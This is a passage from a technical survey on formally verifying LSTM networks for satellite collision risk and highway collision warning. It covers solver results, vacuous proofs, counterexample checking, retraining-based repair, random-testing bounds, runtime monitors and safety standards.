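This is the strongest result for an LSTM on this task, but it depends on the simulation. The network missed about 56 of the 800 test collisions. Real collisions are far rarer than one in two. If one in 1,000 critical approaches would otherwise end in a collision, the same error rates would produce about 190 false warnings for every correct one. The simulation also left out disturbances such as solar storms, which can change the air drag on a satellite without warning.

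Other groups have changed the model. In *Towards Automated Satellite Conjunction Management with Bayesian Deep Learning*, Pinto, Acciarini and colleagues (2020) used the competition data to train an LSTM that also estimates the uncertainty of its predictions. In *Early Prediction of Satellite Collision Probability Using a Hybrid TCN-Transformer Model*, Tok, Yağlıoğlu and colleagues (2026) predict the collision probability in the next message with a different kind of network, which a solver encoding written for LSTMs would not cover.

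### The networks that never predict a high risk

Moradkhani and colleagues used the competition data to test how large an LSTM their method could handle. They trained 23 networks with two LSTM layers and between 20 and 1,000 units in total. Each network took as input seven of the 103 attributes from the last three messages and predicted the logarithm of the final risk. They then used two versions of the solver iSAT to check whether the output could exceed −6.

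The runs had a limit of 24 hours and 300 gigabytes of memory. These are some of the results:

| Network | Variables | Time with iSAT2 | Time with iSAT3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, 100 units | 230,782 | 18 s | 6 s |
| Sigmoid, 200 units | 881,349 | 73 s | 54 s |
| Sigmoid, 400 units | 3,441,142 | 290 s | Over 24 hours |
| Sigmoid, 1,000 units | 15,085,373 | 1,993 s | Out of memory |
| Tanh, 100 units | 231,088 | 22 s | 7 s |
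| Tanh, 120 units | 327,672 | 25 s | Over 24 hours |
| Tanh, 180 units | 718,208 | Over 24 hours | Over 24 hours |

The newer iSAT3 was faster on most of the small networks but finished only 15 of the 23, whereas iSAT2 finished 22. iSAT3 introduces a separate Boolean variable for each bound on a quantity, and the group suspects that this adds too much overhead with millions of quantities.

The two largest networks may not be comparable with the rest. The number of variables grows roughly with the square of the number of units, so the network with 1,000 units should have about 21 million variables, but it has only 15 million. The network with 800 units has a similar shortfall, yet it used 155 times as much memory as the one with 600. The paper doesn't explain the shortfalls or the jump in memory use.

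Every run that finished returned "unsatisfiable". If the encoding is correct, the solver proved that 22 networks never predict a high risk (an output above −6) for any input in the region. This does not prove safety. Moradkhani and colleagues describe such an output as a dangerous condition, but it is a prediction, and a high value is the warning that an operator needs. If the region also includes the competition's test data, those networks would have missed all 150 high-risk approaches.

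A forecast that repeats the latest risk would exceed −6 whenever that risk did. If the latest risk is one of the seven inputs and the region includes values above −6, the networks do worse than that forecast in the cases that matter most.

This failure is plausible because high-risk approaches are rare. More than 60% of the approaches in the database have a final risk of −30 or lower, so ordinary training can pull the predictions far below −6. The last layer alone might then prevent any warning. For example, if its constant term is −20 and the absolute values of its weights add up to less than 14, the output cannot exceed −6, because every hidden state lies between −1 and 1. A solver could prove this for a network of any size without examining the LSTM layers in detail. But some of the tanh networks took much longer to verify, so this cannot explain all the results.

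The paper leaves out the information needed to decide between these explanations. It does not give the names or ranges of the seven inputs, or any network's accuracy or competition score. It also doesn't say how the group split the data into training and test sets, or whether it excluded messages from the last two days. The labels "sigmoid" and "tanh" are also unclear, because an ordinary LSTM uses both functions. The printed equations contain the same errors for this case study as for the highway detector. The results show that iSAT2 can process very large sets of LSTM constraints, but they are no evidence that any of these networks is safe to use.

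### Why the property is harder to write than on a road

The query about the output sets no condition on the messages. A useful safety property would require a warning in particular situations, as the braking rule does for cars. Requiring a high prediction whenever the final risk is high is problematic because the final risk appears only in a later message. Two approaches can produce identical messages until two days before the closest approach, and then a new observation can raise the risk in one and lower it in the other, so no network can predict both correctly from the earlier messages.

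The final risk is also a poor substitute for the actual outcome. It is a calculated probability, and dilution can make it low. Observing the outcome hardly helps, because even without manoeuvres only about one in 10,000 approaches with a probability of 10⁻⁴ would be a collision, so a miss does not prove that a warning was wrong. If the operator moves the satellite, nobody learns whether it would have collided. Uriot and colleagues therefore removed all messages sent before a manoeuvre, which made dangerous examples even rarer.

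Experts do not agree on a rule either. Ravi and colleagues asked six analysts from five organisations whether they would move the satellite in each of 30 close approaches. One analyst chose to manoeuvre in 17 cases and another in only one. All six agreed on just three. They disagreed partly because one organisation acts at a threshold of 10⁻³ and the others at 10⁻⁴. In addition, when the data jumped, some analysts waited for a stable trend, while others treated a sudden rise as a reason to act.

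The input region is also hard to define. A car's successive readings must obey the laws of motion, which rule out most impossible sequences. Successive messages about a close approach, however, all describe the same future moment, and their values change because the trackers have new information. A prediction can therefore jump by kilometres even if neither object has moved unusually. Mashiku and colleagues describe a satellite whose collision risk had disappeared by the third day but returned after solar activity on the fifth, leaving only a day to plan a manoeuvre. An input region that forbids large jumps would exclude such cases.

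The time between messages varies as well, so three messages may cover less than a day or several days. Metz and colleagues therefore summarised the data at six, four and two days before the closest approach. Each step then stands for a fixed time before the approach, but the summaries don't show when the last real observation took place. A property for such a network would need the age of that observation as an input, because an old estimate is more likely to change.

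Counterexamples from the dangerous region, where there are almost no training data, are also harder to interpret than those for road vehicles, because the right prediction for such a series of messages may be unknown.

Some narrower properties avoid this difficulty. An engineer could require a warning when the last three messages all give a probability above 10⁻³ and the tracking data are recent. This would not cover every danger, but a network that failed it would be hard to justify using. Another property could be that the predicted risk never falls when the predicted positions move closer together and everything else stays the same. A solver could check this by comparing two copies of the network, without knowing the right prediction for either. The LSTM of Ravi and colleagues would be a good candidate for these tests because it is fairly small and its simulation provides known outcomes.

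### Computing the possible positions directly

Hobbs, Heidlauf and colleagues (2018), in *Space Debris Collision Detection using Reachability*, dispense with the neural network. They calculate all the positions that each object could reach and check whether any two objects could come too close. In their model, every object follows a fixed ellipse around the Earth, and the only uncertain quantity is its angle $\nu$ along that ellipse. The angle changes according to

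$$\dot{\nu} = \sqrt{\frac{\mu}{p^3}}\,(1 + e\cos\nu)^2$$

where $\mu$ describes the strength of the Earth's gravity, $e$ is how elongated the ellipse is and $p$ sets its size.

Each object has only one uncertain quantity, its starting angle, so the program needs to simulate only the smallest and largest possible angles. An object that starts between them always stays between them. For each short period, the program converts the range of angles into a box in three-dimensional space that contains every possible position of the object. If no two boxes come within the chosen distance, no collision is possible during that period.

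Shorter periods give smaller boxes but require more calculations. The program therefore starts with 0.1 seconds and doubles the period after every successful check. If two boxes come too close, it halves the period and tries again. If they are still too close at 0.1 seconds, it reports a possible collision.

Comparing every pair of objects would take too long for a large catalogue, since 47,360 objects form more than a billion pairs. Hobbs and colleagues instead arrange the boxes in a tree, so that one comparison can rule out whole groups. With 1,000 objects, the program checked one minute of motion in 3.7 seconds, down from 28.3 seconds when it compared every pair. With 5,000 objects, it took 13.9 seconds to check ten seconds of motion, which is slower than real time.

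The result is that, for every starting angle in the given ranges, no two objects come within the chosen distance before the end of the period. A proof about an LSTM cannot establish this, because it concerns only how the network responds to messages. A network that satisfies its property may still receive a message with the wrong position.

But the reachability result holds only for simplified orbits. The model ignores air drag, the Earth's uneven gravity and the pressure of sunlight, and it assumes that the shape and orientation of every orbit are known exactly. The analysis also treats the numerical simulation as accurate without bounding its errors, so the result is not a strict proof even within the model. Hobbs and colleagues suggest giving other orbital quantities their own ranges, but the two simulations per object would then not be enough.

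The method is also too coarse for the decisions operators find difficult. In the tests, each object's starting angle was uncertain by 0.0001 radians, or about 700 metres along the orbit. An object in low orbit travels about 750 metres in 0.1 seconds, so even the smallest boxes are more than a kilometre long. Shorter time periods would shrink the boxes, but real tracking errors along the orbit can exceed ten kilometres. With errors that large, the method would count many harmless approaches as possible collisions.

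Reachability analysis cannot rank these cases. With an uncertainty of 1,000 metres and a predicted miss distance of 500 metres, the possible positions overlap, so the method cannot rule out a collision. But the probability is only 4.4 × 10⁻⁵, and an operator might reasonably decide not to move the satellite. If a more complete orbital model proved that two objects stay apart, the operator could dismiss the warning without consulting a network. For the remaining approaches, the operator still needs an estimate of the collision probability.

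## Checking counterexamples and what to do when no proof is found

In both test cases, the solver's results left open questions that a few quick checks could have settled. It is still unclear whether the highway detector ever warns, and whether the running network really misses the warning at 7 metres. Every verifier result leaves the engineer with more work, which depends on whether the result is a proof, a counterexample or "unknown".

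### After a proof

A proof is vacuous if the property holds for a reason unrelated to the network's judgement. The constraints may contradict each other, for example, or the network may give the same verdict everywhere. Four further queries expose most such cases:

| Query | Expected answer | Meaning of any other answer |
|---|---|---|
| With the network left out, does the region contain a sequence in which the rule requires braking? | Yes | The constraints exclude every dangerous situation |
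| Can the network warn anywhere in the region? | Yes | A proof of "no false warnings" is worthless |
| Can the network stay silent anywhere in the region? | Yes | A proof of "no missed warnings" is worthless |
| Does a property that is known to be false hold? | No, with a counterexample | The encoding or the solver's settings are wrong |

Recordings are often enough to answer the first three questions without a solver. A single recording answers the first two if it lies inside the region, the rule requires braking, and the detector warns. The fourth question requires the solver, since it is a version of the earlier check with a known answer. For example, if the "unsafe" score exceeds the "safe" score by 3 on some recording, the solver must not report a proof that the difference never exceeds 2.

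Some verifiers can only prove that an output always stays within a given set. An engineer can still use them to answer the second and third queries by asking for a proof of the opposite. Fink, Adiego and colleagues describe this in *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN* for a network that controls a cooling tower. To find out whether the fans can ever run in a certain range of speeds, the engineer asks for a proof that they never do. A counterexample is then an input that produces such a speed.

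A region can also contain some inputs but leave out the most important ones. Suppose an engineer requires both cars to travel at 5 metres per second or more, because speed readings are noisy near standstill. This excludes stationary cars, which need the earliest warnings. The engineer should therefore ask for an example of each situation the proof is meant to cover, such as a stationary car or a front car that brakes hard.

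### After a counterexample

The first step is to replay the sequence on the deployed network, with the same rounding and preprocessing as in the car. iSAT usually returns a small box instead of a single sequence, so the engineer has to try the midpoint, the corners and some random points. If none of them fails, a local search can start from the midpoint and change the measurements in small steps that lower the score for "unsafe" relative to the score for "safe". In *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023) used this kind of search on an image classifier. It was about ten times as fast as their verifier and sometimes found worse violations.

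If the deployed network still passes, the engineer can repeat the calculation in high precision. A failure that appears only in high precision means that the network is so close to its decision boundary that rounding changes the result, and the margin in the property should be larger. If both versions pass, either the box contains no failure or the constraints do not describe the network. The engineer can tell which by comparing the value of every gate with the solver's values. The engineer cannot remove the box from the region without a proof, because an unsuccessful search does not show that the box contains no failure. A second run on that box alone, with smaller stopping limits, may produce a proof.

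Once the failure is confirmed, the engineer can check whether real traffic could produce the sequence by working out each car's acceleration from the speeds and gaps and comparing it with the physical limits. Many counterexamples break these limits only slightly. In the possible sequence from the section on safety properties, the gap shrinks from 40 to 38 to 34 metres. A counterexample with the same speeds but a last gap of 33 metres is impossible, though it differs from the possible sequence by only a metre. A linear program can find the nearest sequence that obeys the motion constraints, and if the network also fails on that sequence, the failure is real.

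If the nearest possible sequence passes, the original counterexample may still describe a sensor fault or a vehicle that has just cut in. The engineer then has to decide whether to require the detector to handle such events or to exclude them and record the assumption. For satellites, a jump between two messages is no reason to dismiss a counterexample, because new tracking data often cause such jumps.

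A solver stops at the first violation it finds, which may be unrepresentative. In the highway candidate, for example, a warning would come too late. At the same speeds of 22 and 1 metre per second, a rear car that brakes at once at 8 metres per second squared can avoid a collision at any gap above 27.6 metres if the front car keeps its speed. The rule requires braking at gaps below 57.75 metres, so a query limited to gaps between those two values would show whether the detector also misses warnings that a driver could use.

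### After "unknown"

Before spending more time on a proof, the engineer should search for a counterexample with a fast local method, since even very precise bounds cannot prove a false property. If the search finds nothing, the engineer should tighten the bounds, first by fitting the planes to the property and then by splitting the region.

Splitting has diminishing returns. Plain intervals give a bound of 2.26 on the one-unit cell's memory after three steps, while the true maximum is 1.06. Dividing the range of every input into four equal parts lowers the bound to 1.48, ten parts lower it to 1.22, and twenty to 1.14. A claim that the memory stays below 1.2 is therefore "unknown" with ten parts and proved with twenty. This cell has no feedback from its output, so a verifier can treat each input separately. In a full LSTM, twenty parts for each of three inputs could produce 8,000 combinations.

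A shorter horizon makes the proof easier, but a proof for four readings does not cover a detector that uses ten. Trying shorter horizons can still help diagnose a failed proof. If the proof succeeds for four readings and fails for five, accumulated error is a likely cause. Developers can also change the detector to match the proof by making it reset its memory and reprocess only the latest four readings.

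If the verifier proves the property on most of the boxes but not all, the car can still use the network in the proved boxes and a simpler safeguard in the rest.

### Retraining on counterexamples

The usual way to repair a confirmed failure is to add the counterexamples to the training data, train the network further and verify it again. *SpecRepair* (2021) automates this for feedforward networks. It searches for counterexamples with a fast incomplete method and retrains on the original data, with a penalty for each counterexample that remains. When the search finds no more, the program runs a formal verifier, and if the verifier finds another counterexample, the cycle restarts. If the network still fails after a fixed number of rounds, the program stops. For a collision detector, the braking rule can label any sequence, so developers can also add thousands of sequences close to each counterexample.

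There is no general guarantee that this process ends. Boetius and colleagues proved that it ends for linear models and single neurons, provided that the verifier always returns the worst violation. They also proved that it may run forever if the input region is unbounded or if the verifier returns arbitrary counterexamples. It is not known whether it always ends for neural networks with bounded inputs, which would include a collision detector.

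Their proof for arbitrary counterexamples uses a model with a single parameter, and the same thing can happen to a very simple detector. Suppose it warns at every gap up to $\theta$ metres but should warn at every gap up to 37.5 metres. Each repair raises $\theta$ only enough to cover the latest counterexample. If the solver returns gaps of 10, 15, 17.5 and 18.75 metres, and keeps halving the remaining distance to 20, every counterexample is genuine, but $\theta$ never reaches 20 and the repairs never end. If the solver returned the worst counterexample, 37.5 metres, the process would end in one round. Raising $\theta$ by an extra metre each time would end it within 38 rounds.

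Arbitrary counterexamples caused no such trouble in practice when Boetius and colleagues ran repairs on several kinds of feedforward network, including 100 repairs on Ehlers's collision network. Using the worst violations often reduced the number of rounds, but finding them took so long that repairing the larger networks was usually slower overall.

A bigger worry is that fixing one failure can cause another, because all inputs share the same weights. In the one-unit cell, the claim that the hidden state stays below 0.5 over three steps fails for the inputs 0.4, 0.4, 0.4. Lowering the output gate from 0.731 to 0.63 repairs this by keeping the hidden state below 0.495. But a second property might require a hidden state above 0.45 after two readings of 0.4. The original cell satisfies it with 0.463, while the repaired cell gives 0.40 and fails. An LSTM also uses the same weights at every time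 step, so a change that corrects the output for the last reading also alters how the network processes the first.

Experiments on image classifiers show the same effect. *Arachne* (2019) compares retraining with a method that searches for a few weights to change. Retraining corrected more inputs but also caused more errors on inputs that had been classified correctly. One model's accuracy on its training data still rose from 85.26% to 85.51%, so the overall figure did not reveal the new errors. *NeuRecover* (2022) uses the training history to limit such side effects. *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (2025), a case study on a company's images of cars, warns that retraining does not always correct even the intended defect.

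Measured results for recurrent networks are scarce. The most relevant come from Carr, Jansen and colleagues (2019), in *Counterexample-Guided Strategy Improvement for POMDPs Using Recurrent Neural Networks*. They trained an LSTM to steer an agent across a grid to a goal without hitting fixed or moving obstacles, although the agent could see only nearby cells. They extracted a table from the LSTM with the probability of each move for each observation. A model checker then calculated the exact chance that an agent using this table would succeed. The counterexample was the set of positions with too high a risk of failure. The group improved the choices there, generated new training sequences from those positions and retrained the LSTM, ten times in all.

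On a grid of six by six cells, the counterexample shrank as the chance of success rose. On smaller grids, the final results fell short of those from PRISM-POMDP, a solver that does not use a neural network:

| Grid | Success after ten rounds | Time | Success with PRISM-POMDP | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 0.74 | 14 s | 0.84 | 74 s |
| 4 × 4 | 0.82 | 23 s | 0.93 | 1,035 s |
| 5 × 5 | 0.91 | 34 s | Out of memory | |
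| 30 × 30 | 0.95 | 7 hours | Out of memory | |

This is good evidence that counterexamples can improve an LSTM's training data, but weaker evidence about verified repair, because the guarantee covers the extracted table and, as Carr and colleagues acknowledge, does not carry over to the LSTM. In addition, the total number of risky positions can fall even if retraining makes some safe positions risky.

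*RNNRepair* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2021) instead models how a recurrent network behaves on all its training examples, and uses this model to understand and repair the network's errors. For a detector trained on NGSIM, this analysis might trace a missed warning to a few training sequences that mix data from two vehicles.

After any repair, the developer has to verify every property again, including those that held before. Counterexamples tend to become harder to find with each round, as *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* (2018) reports for image classifiers. This can mean that few failures remain, but a search that finds nothing does not prove there are none.

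### Random testing as a fallback

If the verifier never reaches a proof, random tests can still limit how often the detector fails. Suppose that it fails on a share $e$ or more of all sequences. The chance that $N$ independent random sequences all pass is then at most $(1-e)^N$. If they do all pass, the failure rate is below $e$ with confidence $1-b$, as long as

$$(1-e)^N \le b$$

For $e = 0.001$ and $b = 0.000001$, this requires 13,809 sequences. A limit of one failure in a million requires about 13.8 million, which is feasible because an LSTM with 50 units runs very quickly. These numbers do not depend on the size of the network or the length of the sequences.

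The result applies only to the distribution that produced the samples. If the samples come from ordinary traffic, few of them will be dangerous situations. Rizaldi and colleagues found an unsafe distance in 0.26% of their highway data, so a detector with an overall failure rate just below 0.1% could miss more than a third of the dangerous cases. The tester should sample dangerous situations separately and set a failure limit for them. Successive readings from one drive are not independent, so 13,809 of them provide much less evidence than the formula assumes.

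Uniform sampling from a box has the opposite problem. Under the acceleration limits given earlier, fewer than one in ten million of the three-step sequences in the box are physically possible, so 13,809 random sequences would probably include none of them.

Random tests can also miss a failure that a solver would find. Suppose that a detector with twelve inputs fails only when each input lies in a particular tenth of its range. The failing sequences make up one part in $10^{12}$ of the box, and 13,809 uniform samples have a chance of about one in 70 million of hitting one. A solver won't miss them by chance, because it excludes a part of the box only after proving that it contains no violation.

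Bonassi and colleagues' test of an LSTM model of an acid plant shows how much the sampling matters. Each of the 2,964 random runs lasted 2,000 steps of ten seconds, and the largest output became the limit. The input moved between random levels, holding each for 300 to 2,000 seconds, and the network's starting memory was also random. They repeated the test for ten input ranges and also ran it on a simulator of the plant, which had nearly the same limits as the network. This is reassuring about the range of the outputs, but two systems can have the same range and still respond differently to the same input.

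The formula for the number of runs is cautious, since 1,375 runs would have given the same guarantee for a single limit. The choice of inputs restricts the result more seriously. Every run contained at least ten levels, so the chance that all of them fell in the top 5% of the input range was at most one in $10^{13}$. A valve stuck open would produce such an input, and the guarantee provides almost no information about that case.

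Vengertsev and Sherman (2020), in *Recurrent Neural Network Properties and Their Verification with Monte Carlo Techniques*, used random sampling to check two recurrent networks that predict the next character in a text. They described each network as a system of states and transitions, and checked properties of single states as well as temporal properties, which concern the order of states. Sampling a small fraction of the model was usually enough for the state properties, but the temporal ones required up to 20% of its computations. That percentage does not predict how much of another network must be sampled, because the number of samples needed for a given accuracy does not grow with the number of possible sequences. The networks satisfied the state properties more often than the temporal ones, but according to Vengertsev and Sherman, neither network satisfied the properties often enough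 to count as safe.

The simple formula covers only one property chosen in advance. If an engineer tests a million candidate rules on the same data and keeps those that no sample violates, some may have survived by chance. Dividing $b$ by a million corrects for this and raises the number of sequences from 13,809 to 27,618. In *Probabilistic Verification of Black-Box Systems*, Blohm (2025) extends the idea to infinite families of rules. The sample size depends on the family's Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which is the largest number of points that its rules can divide into "allowed" and "forbidden" in every possible way. Blohm also derives sample sizes for rules in temporal logic, for systems that behave regularly enough. An engineer could use this method to find the combinations of gap, speed and delay at which a detector reliably warns. The method still assumes independent samples from a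 fixed distribution.

*On-the-fly Black-Box Probably Approximately Correct Checking of Recurrent Neural Networks*, by Mayr, Visca and Yovine, presents a method that learns a simple automaton approximating the set of sequences on which a network violates the property. If the automaton accepts no sequence, the method gives an upper limit on the probability of failure. Otherwise it produces sequences on which the network really fails. These automata read a finite set of symbols, so a detector's measurements would first have to be grouped into a few levels.

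### When a monitor is the better safeguard

On a highway, a runtime monitor that applies a distance rule is usually a better safeguard than further attempts at a proof. It responds correctly in every situation the rule covers, including those that neither a solver nor a random test has examined. Each time it intervenes, it also logs a sequence from real traffic on which the network failed, and developers can add these sequences to the training data.

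A monitor usually relies on the same sensors as the network, so a wrong distance measurement can cause errors in both. If the monitor brakes the car by itself, a false alarm can cause a rear-end collision. A cautious rule that assumes a long reaction time will intervene so often in dense traffic that the network has little effect.

For satellites, a simple rule is a poor substitute. A monitor using the probability threshold that Ravi and colleagues tested would have missed two thirds of their simulated collisions.

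*Semi-Supervised Trajectory-Feedback Controller Synthesis for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022) describes a safeguard for an LSTM controller that has no guarantee for all starting states. The safeguard needs no separate rule for choosing the action. At each step, the program simulates random futures and estimates how well the controller will satisfy its requirements on average. If the estimate is negative, the program adjusts the layers after the LSTM before the controller acts. But the average can be good even when a rare collision is possible, and any change to the weights invalidates an earlier proof.

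### What the standards ask for

Fink and colleagues report that three recent documents recommend formal methods for high-risk systems: ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles, ISO/IEC 24029 on the robustness of neural networks, and the technical report ISO/IEC 5469. They describe formal methods as mathematically sound algorithms with a clear meaning and note that this excludes many probabilistic approaches. On that reading, 13,809 successful random tests are useful evidence but do not replace the recommended formal analysis.

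The documents also recommend a procedure for writing the property. A safety engineer first uses a risk analysis to write a general requirement, such as "the car must not hit the vehicle in front". A control engineer then makes it concrete, which for a detector would mean specifying the braking rates and the reaction time. A formal methods specialist translates this specification into constraints for a verifier, and the three repeat the process until they agree. No solver would report that the front car rolls backwards in the braking rule of Moradkhani and colleagues, but such a review could have caught this error.

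Other industries have less guidance. Fink and colleagues point out that IEC 61511, the safety standard for the process industry, does not yet consider neural networks in safety systems. CERN had not yet begun applying the new documents to its own projects. The group's review of verification methods covers only feedforward networks, because LSTMs are significantly harder to verify.
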